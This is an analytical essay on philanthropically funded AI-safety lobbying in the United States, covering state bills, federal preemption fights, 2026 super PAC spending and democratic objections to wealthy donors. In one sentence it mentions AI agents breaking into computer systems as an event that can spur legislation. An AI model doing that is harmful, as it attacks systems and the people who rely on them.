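California's SB 1047 was the first big test of funded lobbying for AI safety. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it, and its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and Economic Security Project Action. The first two have received money from Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

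OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's SB 1047, as did several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Both houses of the state legislature passed it by wide margins. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by the risk of their uses.

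The sponsors got their first bill much further than most bills go, but Newsom vetoed it. He also asked a group of academics to advise him on the most advanced models, and their 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener used the report to write SB 53. Encode, the Secure AI Project and the California arm of Economic Security Project Action sponsored the new bill, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

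SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise safety concerns. It doesn't require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down.

The funded groups can reasonably claim some credit for the law, since they helped keep AI regulation on the agenda through two legislative sessions. Wiener, who needed little persuading, and the academics, whose report gave Newsom a version he could support, can claim some too. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed. The law requires much less of AI companies than SB 1047 would have, and the money companies spent fighting that earlier bill may be part of the reason.

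### New York follows

New York's RAISE Act took a similar path. Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it, with support from Encode and other safety groups, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. Technology investors and trade associations pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to reject or weaken it. She signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The changes cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The signed law kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's, and added an oversight office.

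Bores had studied computer science and worked as a data scientist before entering politics. On the legislative subsidy model, lobbyists would have been useful to him because he already agreed with them, so the bill's passage doesn't show that they changed his mind. It is harder to tell whether New York would have passed a similar law without them. California's example gave Hochul a text to copy, and the safety groups had worked on that text too, so any credit they deserve in New York depends partly on how much they deserve in California.

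### Ninety-nine votes to one

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Technology companies and investors wanted a single national policy. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied this moratorium to federal broadband money, then agreed on a shorter version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Blackburn abandoned the deal, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

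That margin makes the opponents look stronger than they were, because some senators who had been prepared to accept a moratorium voted to remove it once it was bound to lose. The outcome was decided earlier, when Blackburn and a few other Republicans refused to accept the moratorium.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Encode and other funded groups campaigned against the moratorium, and ARI helped to organise the letter from 260 state lawmakers. Forty state attorneys general also objected, as did Republican governors, unions, child-safety groups and the music industry, whose opposition mattered to a senator from Tennessee. Most of these other opponents had their own reasons to object, and many had their own money. The funded groups probably made the coalition larger and quicker to act, but there is little reason to think it would have failed to form without them. They also had the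 easier job of defending state laws already in force.

### A federal bill that safety groups fought

A year later, safety groups had to decide whether to accept preemption in return for federal rules. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of a Great American AI Act. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. The sponsors wanted comments before formally introducing a bill, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) explains.

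Leicht argues in *The Flood* that the bipartisan AI draft, which proposed preempting state laws for three years, would have brought real safety gains. The draft offered a federal version of the most ambitious state laws, made them easier to enforce and gave more money to the government's AI standards centre. Yet prominent safety groups forcefully rejected it. One told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). ARI ran advertisements against Trahan that linked preemption to murders and school shootings, and one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. According to Leicht, the campaign didn't mention the draft's effects on safety.

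Leicht, who liked the draft, thinks the groups had two reasons for this. They expected a better deal later, as voters became more worried and states passed more laws. They also had to keep together the alliance that had beaten the moratorium, and most of its members would never have traded state laws on children or jobs for rules on catastrophic risk.

ARI's campaign may have discouraged some co-sponsors, but it is hard to give the campaign much credit or blame for the draft's fate. House Democrats had rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. Even Leicht thinks the draft was almost certain to fail. He worries more that what happened to Trahan will discourage the next legislator with an unorthodox idea.

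In July, members of both parties introduced part of the draft as a separate House bill, which would require audits and transparency reports from the leading developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). If the sponsors separated these rules from the larger package because of the fight over preemption, the campaign helped produce a bill that safety groups should prefer. But the sponsors may equally have thought that a smaller bill would be easier to pass.

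The draft is also the best evidence that state lobbying can affect Congress. Obernolte and Trahan built their proposal around rules that states had passed first, and those rules were part of the reason industry badly wanted preemption. A group that helps pass a law in California can change what members of Congress bargain over, even if it never wins a vote in Congress.

### Congress in December 2026

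Congress had not passed a general law on the safety of advanced AI by early December 2026. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported in September that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate but might take a long time to do so. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson the same week to delay a recess until members had passed safeguards. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation.

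Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November and will then control them, but they will still need 60 votes to get most bills through the Senate, and President Trump can veto whatever they pass. Defenders of existing policy, which at the federal level means few rules, will keep their advantage.

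### Twenty million dollars and Micah Lasher

Leading the Future, the industry-backed super PAC, chose Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress in New York's 12th district. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the PAC spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary, and that the Public First network spent about $15 million for him. Outside spending by all groups totaled over $40 million, more than in any other House primary of the cycle.

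Bores came second to Micah Lasher, a defeat for the safety network, which had nearly twice as much money in the race as its opponent. It was an odd victory for Leading the Future, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The industry's money may have helped one supporter of regulation reach Congress instead of another.

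It may not even have done that. Leicht describes Lasher as having been the presumptive nominee from the start. If so, Bores might have lost by a similar margin if neither network had spent anything, or by a larger one if only Leading the Future had. The result doesn't show which is true.

Bores thought the money had drawn more attention to AI as a political issue, according to Bot Mutiny. Public First's supporters also spent to stop Leading the Future from becoming known as a group that could end a career at will. On that reasoning, the $15 million was meant to reassure legislators elsewhere. Bot Mutiny puts the two networks' combined spending on Bores at $21.3 million, which is slightly below the press figures and 42 per cent of everything they spent on primaries.

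### What happened in November

By the general election, the safety side had spent more than industry on candidates, despite having raised less. Using election filings available on 6 November, Gage counts $44.4 million in spending by the safety and anti-industry groups and $27.9 million by the Leading the Future network. Other trackers count slightly different sets of committees. Sataua reports $79 million for all AI super PACs across 68 seats.

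Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a competitive race. Two linked committees spent $4.8 million on her. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. Leading the Future also lost House races in Montana and North Carolina.

The safety network did better with Democrats than with Republicans. One of its winners was Wiener, the author of California's two bills, who won a safe Democratic seat in San Francisco. These are the results of the main general election races that Gage lists for each network, leaving out Leading the Future's many safe seats:

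| Candidates backed | Public First network | Leading the Future network |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Won 4 of 4 | Won 1 of 1 |
| Republicans | Won 1 of 5 | Won 0 of 3 |

All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, regardless of which network backed them. In Florida's 25th district, where the two networks opposed each other, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First, although Public First had spent about three times as much. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats nationally, so party affiliation explains these results far better than the networks' spending does.

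Two newer groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, attacked six and five candidates close to the industry, respectively, and all of them lost. Gage calls this 11 for 11 but warns that most of the targets were Republicans in a bad year for Republicans. Both groups targeted Jon Husted of Ohio, so only ten people lost. The most informative case is Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat in Los Angeles, because a Democratic wave can't easily explain his defeat, but he is only one candidate.

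A political group can easily achieve a high success rate by backing candidates who are already likely to win. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake advertised a 92 per cent success rate for 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that crypto and AI super PACs together lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called.

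In an exit poll, 56 per cent said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, and local voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But in *AISN #85*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note that more people named other factors, including corruption and the cost of living. They consider AI's effect on the congressional results unclear, although the Center would have had good reason to claim more.

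### Costs of joining the fight

Spending by one side prompts spending by the other. Jacob Eliosoff and other safety donors started giving because of Leading the Future, and each side has since used the other's budget to raise money. Leicht argues that opponents can spend less than a visible campaign and still derail it through attention and scandal. Both networks want to prove that they can decide elections, so they tend to spend on the same races. Much of the money spent in New York's 12th district probably cancelled out.

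The fighting may also scare candidates away from the issue. Soon after the New York primary, Leicht reported that congressional leaders were encouraging members not to take a stand on AI, and that some candidates wouldn't discuss it at all. This is the opposite of what donors such as Eliosoff wanted.

By November, Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races had run advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) collects victory speeches on the same themes, including one in which Sherrod Brown said "I do not work for data centers." So the fear that candidates would stay silent about AI looks exaggerated, at least for Democrats. But a candidate can condemn a data centre's electricity use without having a view on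 how a company should test its models, which is the subject safety lobbyists most want legislators to discuss.

AI policy is also becoming more partisan. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, describes a Newsweek scorecard that rates members of Congress from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster). On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, although the parties were more mixed on AI overall. AI-sceptic groups had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and under $1 million attacking Democrats. Funders once held back from advocacy because they feared this kind of split.

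### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

In September 2026 the Trump administration publicly attacked effective altruism, the movement behind much of the funding. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, and Trump called the idea of AI taking over a hoax. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a Trump adviser, described organisations linked to effective altruism as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher rules.

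The attacks followed warnings from AI leaders, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and calls for slower development. Lobbying wasn't the immediate cause, but years of grants from a few donors with similar beliefs gave officials an identifiable target. They could dismiss a proposal by pointing to its funders, which is harder to do with a proposal from, say, forty attorneys general. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes the attacks as an attempt to discredit worries about AI before they lead to laws.

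There is no sign that the attacks calmed the public, if that was their aim. A CNN poll published on 24 September found that more than 75 per cent of people had fears and concerns about the growth of AI. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and suggests that hostility to AI had grown since the attacks began. That is plausible but unproven, because neither poll is compared with an earlier one that asked the same question, and some of the polling may have begun before the attacks. The November exit poll, which was taken after the attacks, shows that AI mattered to many voters, but not whether the attacks changed how much it mattered.

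National polls also might not show the main damage. A safety bill in the next Congress will need Republican votes in the Senate and either the signature of a president who has called the risk a hoax or enough votes to override his veto. If Republican senators come to see AI safety as a Democratic donors' cause, a rise in public concern won't necessarily make up for that.

### How anyone could tell

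Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, told Curi before the vote that the election would test whether candidates who took industry money and opposed real regulation would lose, and whether people would clearly see those choices as a central reason. Many of these candidates did lose. The second part is much harder to judge because, as in all these cases, nobody can see what would have happened without the money.

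Comparing funded and unfunded bills would give a misleading estimate of lobbying's effect. Lobbyists choose bills that have keen sponsors and a chance of passing, so their bills would do better than average even if the lobbyists did nothing. Donors also give heavily in emergencies, which can make lobbying look less effective than it is. Events unrelated to lobbying, such as AI agents breaking into computer systems, can also prompt legislators to act and donors to give in the same month.

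The small number of bills also makes the effect of lobbying hard to measure. If lobbying raised a bill's chance of passing from 20 to 30 per cent, that would be a very good return on a few million dollars. But by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 290 bills with lobbying and 290 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Funded safety groups have sponsored only a handful of major bills, so their record so far would look much the same whether their lobbying was excellent value or nearly worthless.

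For elections, a better comparison would take Republicans in districts that forecasters had rated equally competitive and compare the swing against those the safety groups attacked with the swing against those they left alone. If the swing averaged nine points against the targets and eight against the others, the attacks would account for at most about one point, and the national swing would account for the rest. This would help separate the effect of AI money from the national mood, but it would still miss legislators who changed their positions to avoid becoming targets.

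A funder could test the effect of lobbying itself by randomizing which offices are lobbied. A group with enough staff to brief 100 of 200 similar legislative offices could choose the 100 at random, then count how many offices in each half co-sponsored a bill or adopted a suggested amendment. Both happen far more often than a bill becomes law, so an effect would be easier to detect. But staff in different offices talk to each other, so the briefings could also influence offices that weren't briefed, and an increase in co-sponsorship wouldn't show that the bill was more likely to pass. Lobbyists would also have to leave half the offices alone, and few would agree to that just before an important vote.

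## Is it democratic for wealthy donors to speak for the public?

Even if donors' lobbying produced an excellent law, their wealth would have given them more say over it than other citizens had. Several political philosophers object to this, whatever the donors' motives. The usual replies weaken the objection but don't fully answer it. But other ways of paying for the public's side of the argument are slow or have their own problems, so how donors use their power in the meantime matters a great deal.

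### Public-spirited influence

Emma Saunders-Hastings, a political theorist at Ohio State University, argues in *Plutocratic Philanthropy* (2018) that an elite's influence can be undemocratic even if the elite is public-spirited, and even if the influence bypasses formal political institutions. She thinks the usual worry about money in politics, that rich people buy favours for themselves, is too narrow.

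In her view, democracy is valuable because it lets people deal with each other as equals. Donors can undermine this by taking control of matters that concern everyone, or by acting on their own judgement of what is good for people instead of those people's judgement. Lobbying for AI safety risks both, because a law on advanced AI binds the whole country, and some of the people it is meant to protect might prefer faster development and earlier medical progress.

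Claremont Review of Books' *Doing Good and Doing Well* quotes her as calling it "presumptively objectionable" for the very rich to control matters of common concern. Because the objection is only presumptive, donors can still try to show that their case is an exception.

The philosopher Ted Lechterman argues in *The Tyranny of Generosity* (2022) that donations let minorities pay for things a majority won't fund and keep civil society independent of government. But where wealth is very unequal and gifts have no limit, he argues, the groups that shape public debate will lean towards what rich people want. He writes that "being economically fortunate should not necessarily make someone more politically fortunate."

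Lechterman also identifies a dilemma for effective altruists, which Saunders-Hastings describes in *Critical Dialogue*, their exchange of reviews. Political institutions affect welfare so much that donors who want to do the most good must either try to influence them, perhaps undemocratically, or settle for softening the effects of bad ones. Lechterman was discussing aid to other countries, but AI safety funders face a similar choice at home between lobbying for laws and paying for research that would be useful even if no law passed.

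AI donors aren't unusual in wanting to change policy. *Policy Plutocrats* (2016) found that more than half of almost 200 leading philanthropists had serious policy ambitions. It also found that these donors support groups that amplify the voices of unorganised and marginalised people, as many AI donors say they do.

Some complaints about rich donors are really complaints about their policies. The education writer Diane Ravitch criticised the Gates, Broad and Walton foundations for promoting school reform. In Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, the Stanford political scientist Rob Reich wonders whether she would have celebrated if they had promoted the reforms she preferred. Likewise, in the debate over AI, someone who objects to Dustin Moskovitz's political money but not to Marc Andreessen's, or the reverse, probably doesn't object to rich people's influence as such.

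### The taxpayer's share

Reich does object to it as such, and points out that taxpayers help to pay for it. In an article for Stanford Social Innovation Review about his book *Just Giving*, he imagines two people who each give $1,000 to a food bank in 2017. One earns the median income and saves at most $150 in tax, while the other is in the top 1 per cent and saves $390, so the public contributes more than twice as much to the rich person's gift. Reich would prefer to offer everyone the same tax credit, for example 25 per cent of what they give, up to a yearly limit of $1,000.

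The tax argument is weaker against lobbying than against philanthropy in general, because donors can't claim a charitable deduction for gifts to 501(c)(4) groups. It does apply to the research, briefings and public campaigns that charities pay for with deductible gifts.

Reich thinks the main problem would remain even if the tax rules changed. If everyone got the same tax credit, Bill Gates would still have far more effect on civil society than Reich does. People who dislike a company's products can stop buying them, and people who dislike a politician can vote for someone else, but people who dislike a foundation can't do either.

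### Experiments and campaigns

Reich nevertheless defends foundations, within limits. In *Repugnant to the Very Idea of a Democratic Society?* he calls them "institutional oddities" that promote the voices of the rich, but argues that they can redeem themselves through discovery, meaning long-term experiments in social policy. Companies won't pay for experiments they don't expect to profit from, and politicians have to think about the next election, but a foundation can wait for results and risk failure.

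Reich also considers the pluralist defence that private money can support a wider range of public goods than government would. According to a review of *Just Giving*, these include goods that serve future generations and people with unusual interests. Reich is less sure of this defence, because ordinary people's donations could do the same.

The early funding of AI safety fits the discovery argument well. In 2015, few companies or governments would pay for research on catastrophic AI risk, but Open Philanthropy did. The argument also fits paying think tanks to work out how a government might check on exported chips.

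Lobbying is harder to defend as discovery. Reich accepts advocacy by foundations if their policy innovations "come to win the approval of citizens and public officials." California's SB 53 meets that standard at least for officials, because an elected legislature and governor approved it. But a lobbyist's job is to obtain that approval, and a super PAC tries to replace officials who withhold it. Reich's argument therefore gives donors less support as they move from testing ideas to campaigning for them.

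The argument also depends on foundations being free from outside pressure. Larry Kramer, then president of the Hewlett Foundation, said that public scrutiny made him feel accountable. Reich replied that a foundation anxious about its reputation will avoid risks, which makes it worse at discovery. But while freedom from accountability helps a foundation run experiments, it is a drawback when the foundation pushes for laws that other people will have to obey, so funders who do both can't use the same defence for each.

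Saunders-Hastings doubts that society needs rich people for discovery. In *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, also in Boston Review, she proposes taxing philanthropists and holding a contest for the proceeds. Anyone could propose a use for the money, and a jury or lottery would pick the winners, who might each receive $10 million or $50 million. Two $10 million awards would equal the estimated $20 million that went to direct AI safety advocacy in a year.

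Reich thinks this resembles the grants that the National Science Foundation already makes, and that politicians would interfere. He cites a Senate vote to stop nearly all of that foundation's funding for political science. Such interference is a serious worry for AI safety while the president dismisses the risk. It is a reason to have some money that the government doesn't control, though not necessarily to have a few billionaires control it.

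### Can rich donors cancel each other out?

Donors who accept that wealth shouldn't buy influence can still argue that their opponents are buying it, and that staying out would only make things worse. To see how far this argument holds, suppose a country has 98 ordinary citizens with one unit of influence each, of whom 60 want a rule on AI and 38 don't. It also has two billionaires with 50 units each, one for the rule and one against.

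| Who takes part | For the rule | Against the rule | Citizens' share of all influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens only | 60 | 38 | 100% |
| Citizens and the billionaire who opposes the rule | 60 | 88 | 66% |
| Citizens and both billionaires | 110 | 88 | 49% |

When the billionaire who supports the rule joins in, the majority gets its way again, and donors can fairly call that a democratic gain. But the citizens' share of the influence has fallen from two thirds to less than half, and the majority now wins only because a billionaire happens to agree with it.

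Rich donors also don't balance each other on questions where they agree. Suppose both billionaires want more data centres, and 60 of the 98 citizens don't. Those 60 lose by 88 to 60 if one billionaire is involved, and by 138 to 60 if both are. Donors who are rivals on catastrophic risk may have similar views on other technology policy, since many of them made their money in the same industry.

Saunders-Hastings makes a related point against the idea that rich donors are a useful check on government. She asks whether the official orthodoxy they are supposed to correct under-represents the views of the rich. On AI the answer is mixed, because some rich people have had extensive access to the White House, while the Defense Department has aimed slogans at others.

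Adding a second set of rich donors can make policy on a particular bill more responsive to the public. Legislators hear a wider range of views, but influence is no more equal than before.

### What the polls support

Donors have a stronger claim to speak for the public if most people want what the donors are lobbying for. Americans favour AI regulation in general. In 2025 Gallup asked roughly 3,000 adults to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose to keep the rules and 9 per cent chose speed.

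The result is lopsided, and the question was fair because both options mentioned a downside. But respondents could have chosen the rules because they worried about stolen passwords. The question also didn't specify which rules would apply, how much they would slow development, or who would enforce them.

Polls from 2026 found high levels of worry about AI, but people who are worried don't necessarily support a particular bill. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, mainly because of concerns about the environment and quality of life. A group that wants safety tests for advanced models can't count those people as supporters. It also can't count everyone in the Politico poll who saw a risk of AI destroying humanity, because someone who sees a moderate risk might want a treaty, a ban, or an American lead over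 China. Forlini reports the Politico poll without giving the question's wording or the sample size.

Support for a specific bill depends heavily on how the pollster describes it. In the summer of 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, ran three polls of Californians on SB 1047 and found between 59 and 70 per cent in support. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, commissioned a poll in which the pollster told respondents that the bill would create a new state regulator and could cost small start-ups tens of millions of dollars in fines. In that poll, 28 per cent supported the bill and 46 per cent opposed it.

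Most of the people in these polls had probably never thought about SB 1047 before, so it would be wrong to say that the public did or didn't support the bill. Legislators can learn from public opinion that people want AI companies to face some rules, but not whether developers should report an accident within 72 hours or 15 days. Much of what lobbyists do concerns details like that.

Even if donors' views matched public opinion perfectly, the objection from equality would remain, just as an unelected mayor would still be undemocratic if he always followed the polls. Donors might also continue if the public changed its mind. Coefficient Giving agrees with the majority, but it relies on its own judgement of the risks and began funding work on AI years before most voters had a view.

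### "You can't stop this flood"

Anton Leicht is more resigned. He expects employees of the leading AI companies to become very rich as those companies go public, and many of them to spend money on politics. He admits that helping them to spend it well may look "undemocratic, technocratic, elitist". He says he would have preferred to work on campaign finance reform, but that the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision stands and the money will enter politics anyway.

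He therefore wants the money spread across many organisations with different politics and different ideas about safety. His potential donors disagree widely. Some want companies to keep their most powerful models internal, while others think that releasing them gradually to the public is the only way to make them safe. Some want the companies named as responsible stewards, and others want the government to nationalise them.

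Spreading the money across more donors and groups would have democratic benefits. No single donor could decide what counts as the safety position, and legislators could choose between several proposals instead of accepting or rejecting one. A group with ten funders can also survive if it offends one of them and loses that funding.

But Leicht wants organisations in Washington to represent the beliefs of donors and experts more faithfully. Diversifying the donors won't provide a lobbyist for an opinion that is common in Ohio if no rich person in San Francisco holds it.

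The claim that the money will be spent anyway is also a poor justification for any one gift. Each donor can decide whether to give, and whether to pay for a campaign, a study or something that ordinary people control. If all the donors assume that the money will be spent regardless, they help to make it true. Leicht's argument is most convincing as advice to people who have already decided to spend.

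### Speaking for people who don't exist yet

Future people have no votes or money, so the equality objection does not seem to apply to them. If nobody else will consult them, a donor who speaks for them does not reduce their political influence and may be the only one representing them.

Donors can speak for future people best on interests that almost any future person would share. We know without asking that people born in 2100 would rather humanity hadn't suffered a catastrophe before their birth. Donors can speak for them much less well on particular policies, since donors on opposite sides can both claim to represent future people. Present-day citizens are not the people being represented, but they have to obey the law, so they have lost some influence over it even if future people have lost none.

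Public officials, and not only rich donors, can speak for future people. Since 2016 Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions. The commissioner can publish criticism but can't block a decision. Congress has no equivalent, so American donors can fairly say that nobody else does this job now.

### Who elected Oxfam?

The Economist asked this question in 2000 about charities and protest groups that claimed to act for the world's poor. Political theorists have since tried to work out what could make such a group legitimate without an election.

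Montanaro, in *Who Elected Oxfam?*, calls these groups self-appointed representatives. Martin Luther King Jr. was one, since he spoke for millions of Black Americans who had never voted for him. On Montanaro's account, people become such representatives when they claim to speak for others and a relevant audience, such as a government, accepts the claim. A lobbyist who tells senators what the public needs therefore represents the public if the senators accept the lobbyist as its representative, whether or not any member of the public agreed.

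Montanaro thinks that such representatives can be good for democracy, especially when they speak for people whom elections serve badly. But she keeps two tests from electoral politics: the people represented should have some way to authorise the representative and some way to hold them accountable. Without these, she warns, a group's loyalty may shift towards its funders.

Most donor-funded AI groups do poorly on both tests, because their funders have far more power over them than the public does. The people from whom safety funders draw ideas and staff aren't a cross-section of the public either. Forlini cites a 2024 survey of effective altruists in which about 69 per cent were male, 75 per cent were white and 70 per cent leaned left, with an average age of 32. Montanaro suggests this may matter less than it seems, because communities may care less about whether representatives resemble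 them than about whether those representatives communicate with them and get results.

Unelected advocates may also make people feel better represented. The Loop's *How unelected representatives are reshaping democracy* describes an experiment in Sweden, Germany, Italy and Romania that exposed people to activists who shared their views. This exposure could raise satisfaction with democracy, particularly among those whose party was out of government. But people could feel represented by such an activist without having any control over what the activist did or knowing who was paying.

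*The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation* (Rubenstein 2014) argues that elections are the wrong comparison. International charities sometimes represent people, but most deny it. In one survey, fewer than 10 per cent claimed to speak for people or organisations in poorer countries. Accusing a charity of being a bad representative has little force if it can reply that it never claimed to be one. Rubenstein would treat these charities as having something like government power, and ask mainly whether they misuse it.

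One of her cases is a warning to anyone who writes laws on behalf of others. In 2010 Congress passed a provision on "conflict minerals" as part of the Dodd-Frank financial reforms. It requires companies to show whether minerals in their products came from the Democratic Republic of Congo and, if so, that those minerals didn't contribute to the fighting there. Two advocacy groups, Enough and Global Witness, wrote the provision with John Prendergast of the International Crisis Group.

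Academics and activists, some of them Congolese, had predicted that the law would make mining companies leave and put tens of thousands of miners out of work, while doing little to reduce the violence. Rubenstein judges that this largely happened, though Enough disagreed. Congolese civil society groups estimated that the law had seriously harmed 5 million to 12 million people, counting miners and their dependants. One critic complained that congressional staff had let Enough choose most of the witnesses at hearings, so legislators heard little from opponents.

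Rubenstein contrasts this with a 2011 report on health insurance in Ghana, which Oxfam commissioned with three Ghanaian organisations. Official figures implied that the national scheme covered 62 per cent of the population, but the report said the true figure could be as low as 18 per cent. Ghana's insurance authority attacked the report as sloppy, but later changed how it counted and published a much lower estimate. Rubenstein thinks Oxfam acted more democratically than Enough, although nobody had elected either of them, which suggests that the lack of an election can't be the whole problem.

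Applied to AI, her approach would judge a group by its conduct, including whether it helped legislators hear from people its bill would burden and whether it told them about opposing evidence. By this standard, ARI's advertisements against Lori Trahan look bad if Leicht is right that they left out what her draft would have done for safety. The standard applies even to a group that says it speaks only for itself.

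It is hard to decide who should judge whether a group has misused its power. If the group or its funder does, the public depends on a rich person's self-restraint, which is the sort of relationship Saunders-Hastings objects to. An outside judge would need a way to impose consequences, which is again a form of accountability. Restraint is worth asking for now because donors can adopt it without waiting for a new law, but it can't replace outside control.

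In his reply to Saunders-Hastings in *Critical Dialogue*, Lechterman suggests a compromise: powerful philanthropists could give the people affected by their decisions some input and oversight until democratic regulation is in place. A funder of AI lobbying could, for example, let a randomly selected panel of citizens reject a position before its grantees campaign for it. Few donors would welcome such a panel, but it would cost very little compared with a campaign, and a funder could set it up within months.

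Funders could also give their grantees more independence. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin worries that a foundation's lack of accountability spreads to the organisations it supports when it sits on their boards or takes part in their decisions. Leicht notes that good political operatives won't take tactical orders from safety funders, and advises funders to accept this. An independent group still isn't accountable to the public, but its members or board could correct a donor's mistake.

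### Paying for the public's side in other ways

Donors could eventually become less necessary. Several methods of funding or organising public representation already exist, mostly outside AI policy.

| Method | Who chooses the position | Rough cost | How soon it could start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership group | Paying members, or leaders they can remove | 28,000 people paying $50 a year would cover ARI's average lobbying bill, before the cost of recruiting them | Years for a new group, much less for an existing one |
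| Vouchers for non-profits | Non-profits that compete for citizens' vouchers | $13.5 billion a year if 270 million adults each used a $50 voucher | At least two years, judging by Seattle's election vouchers |
| Public consumer advocate | An appointed official | Often a few million dollars a year | Needs a new law and a regulator to appear before |
| Citizens' assembly | Randomly selected people | About £520,000 for Climate Assembly UK | About 15 months from announcement to final report in that case |
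| Government operating grants | Non-profits, within plans that officials approve | About €15 million a year for environmental groups in the EU | Within a yearly grant round if a programme exists |

Members can leave a group that stops serving them, which gives the group a reason to listen to them. But dues made up less than half of citizen groups' income in Walker's survey, and a group's members are only part of the public. Saunders-Hastings makes the latter point about giving circles, in which middle-class donors pool their money and choose causes together. According to Lechterman's review, she considers them "highly deliberative aristocratic" bodies because their members deliberate as equals but have power over people outside the circle.

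Vouchers would let everyone help fund public debate. Seattle voters approved a voucher scheme in 2015, and since 2017 the city has sent residents four $25 vouchers to give to candidates for city office. Fewer than one in ten residents used them in the first few elections. Lechterman proposes a similar scheme for non-profits, with a much stricter rule for the rich. Non-profits could fund work that shapes public debate only with vouchers, and people who wanted to give more would have to buy extra vouchers at a rising price.

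Rising voucher prices could make large donations far more expensive. Suppose the first extra $50 voucher cost $50 and each one after that cost $1 more. A donor would pay $9,950 to give a group $5,000, and about $201 million to give it $1 million. The scheme would make influence far more equal, but it would be very unlikely to survive in the United States under current Supreme Court doctrine on political spending. Reich's equal tax credit would be easier to enact but would do less, because rich people could still give as much as they liked.

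Most American states have a consumer advocate who argues for customers when a gas or electricity company asks to raise its prices. Customers usually pay for this through their bills, which solves Olson's problem by making everyone contribute a tiny amount. These advocates already take part in disputes over who should pay for data centres' electricity. But the arrangement depends on a regulator that holds hearings and has to consider the evidence, and no American regulator does this for advanced AI models. An advocate who answers to a governor may also stop speaking up when a new governor takes office.

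Citizens' assemblies come closest to letting the public speak for itself. In Ireland, 99 randomly selected citizens discussed abortion in 2016 and 2017 and recommended changing the constitution, and voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. In Britain, six parliamentary committees set up Climate Assembly UK, and two charitable foundations paid for about three quarters of it. This is a promising model for AI donors, because they would fund the discussion without choosing its conclusions. But an assembly meets for only a few months, so it can't follow a bill through committees, and legislators can ignore its advice.

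Europe has gone furthest in paying non-profits directly, and the practice has had drawbacks. The EU's LIFE programme gives environmental groups operating grants for general costs such as staff and offices. Early in 2025, centre-right members of the European Parliament accused the European Commission of using these grants to pay groups to lobby the Parliament for the Commission's own environmental policies. In April the Commission acknowledged that some of the groups' work plans had included undue lobbying. The same month, the EU's Court of Auditors criticised EU funding of non-profits as opaque. Supporters of the grants replied that companies could afford far more lobbyists, and that weakening the groups would make the imbalance worse.

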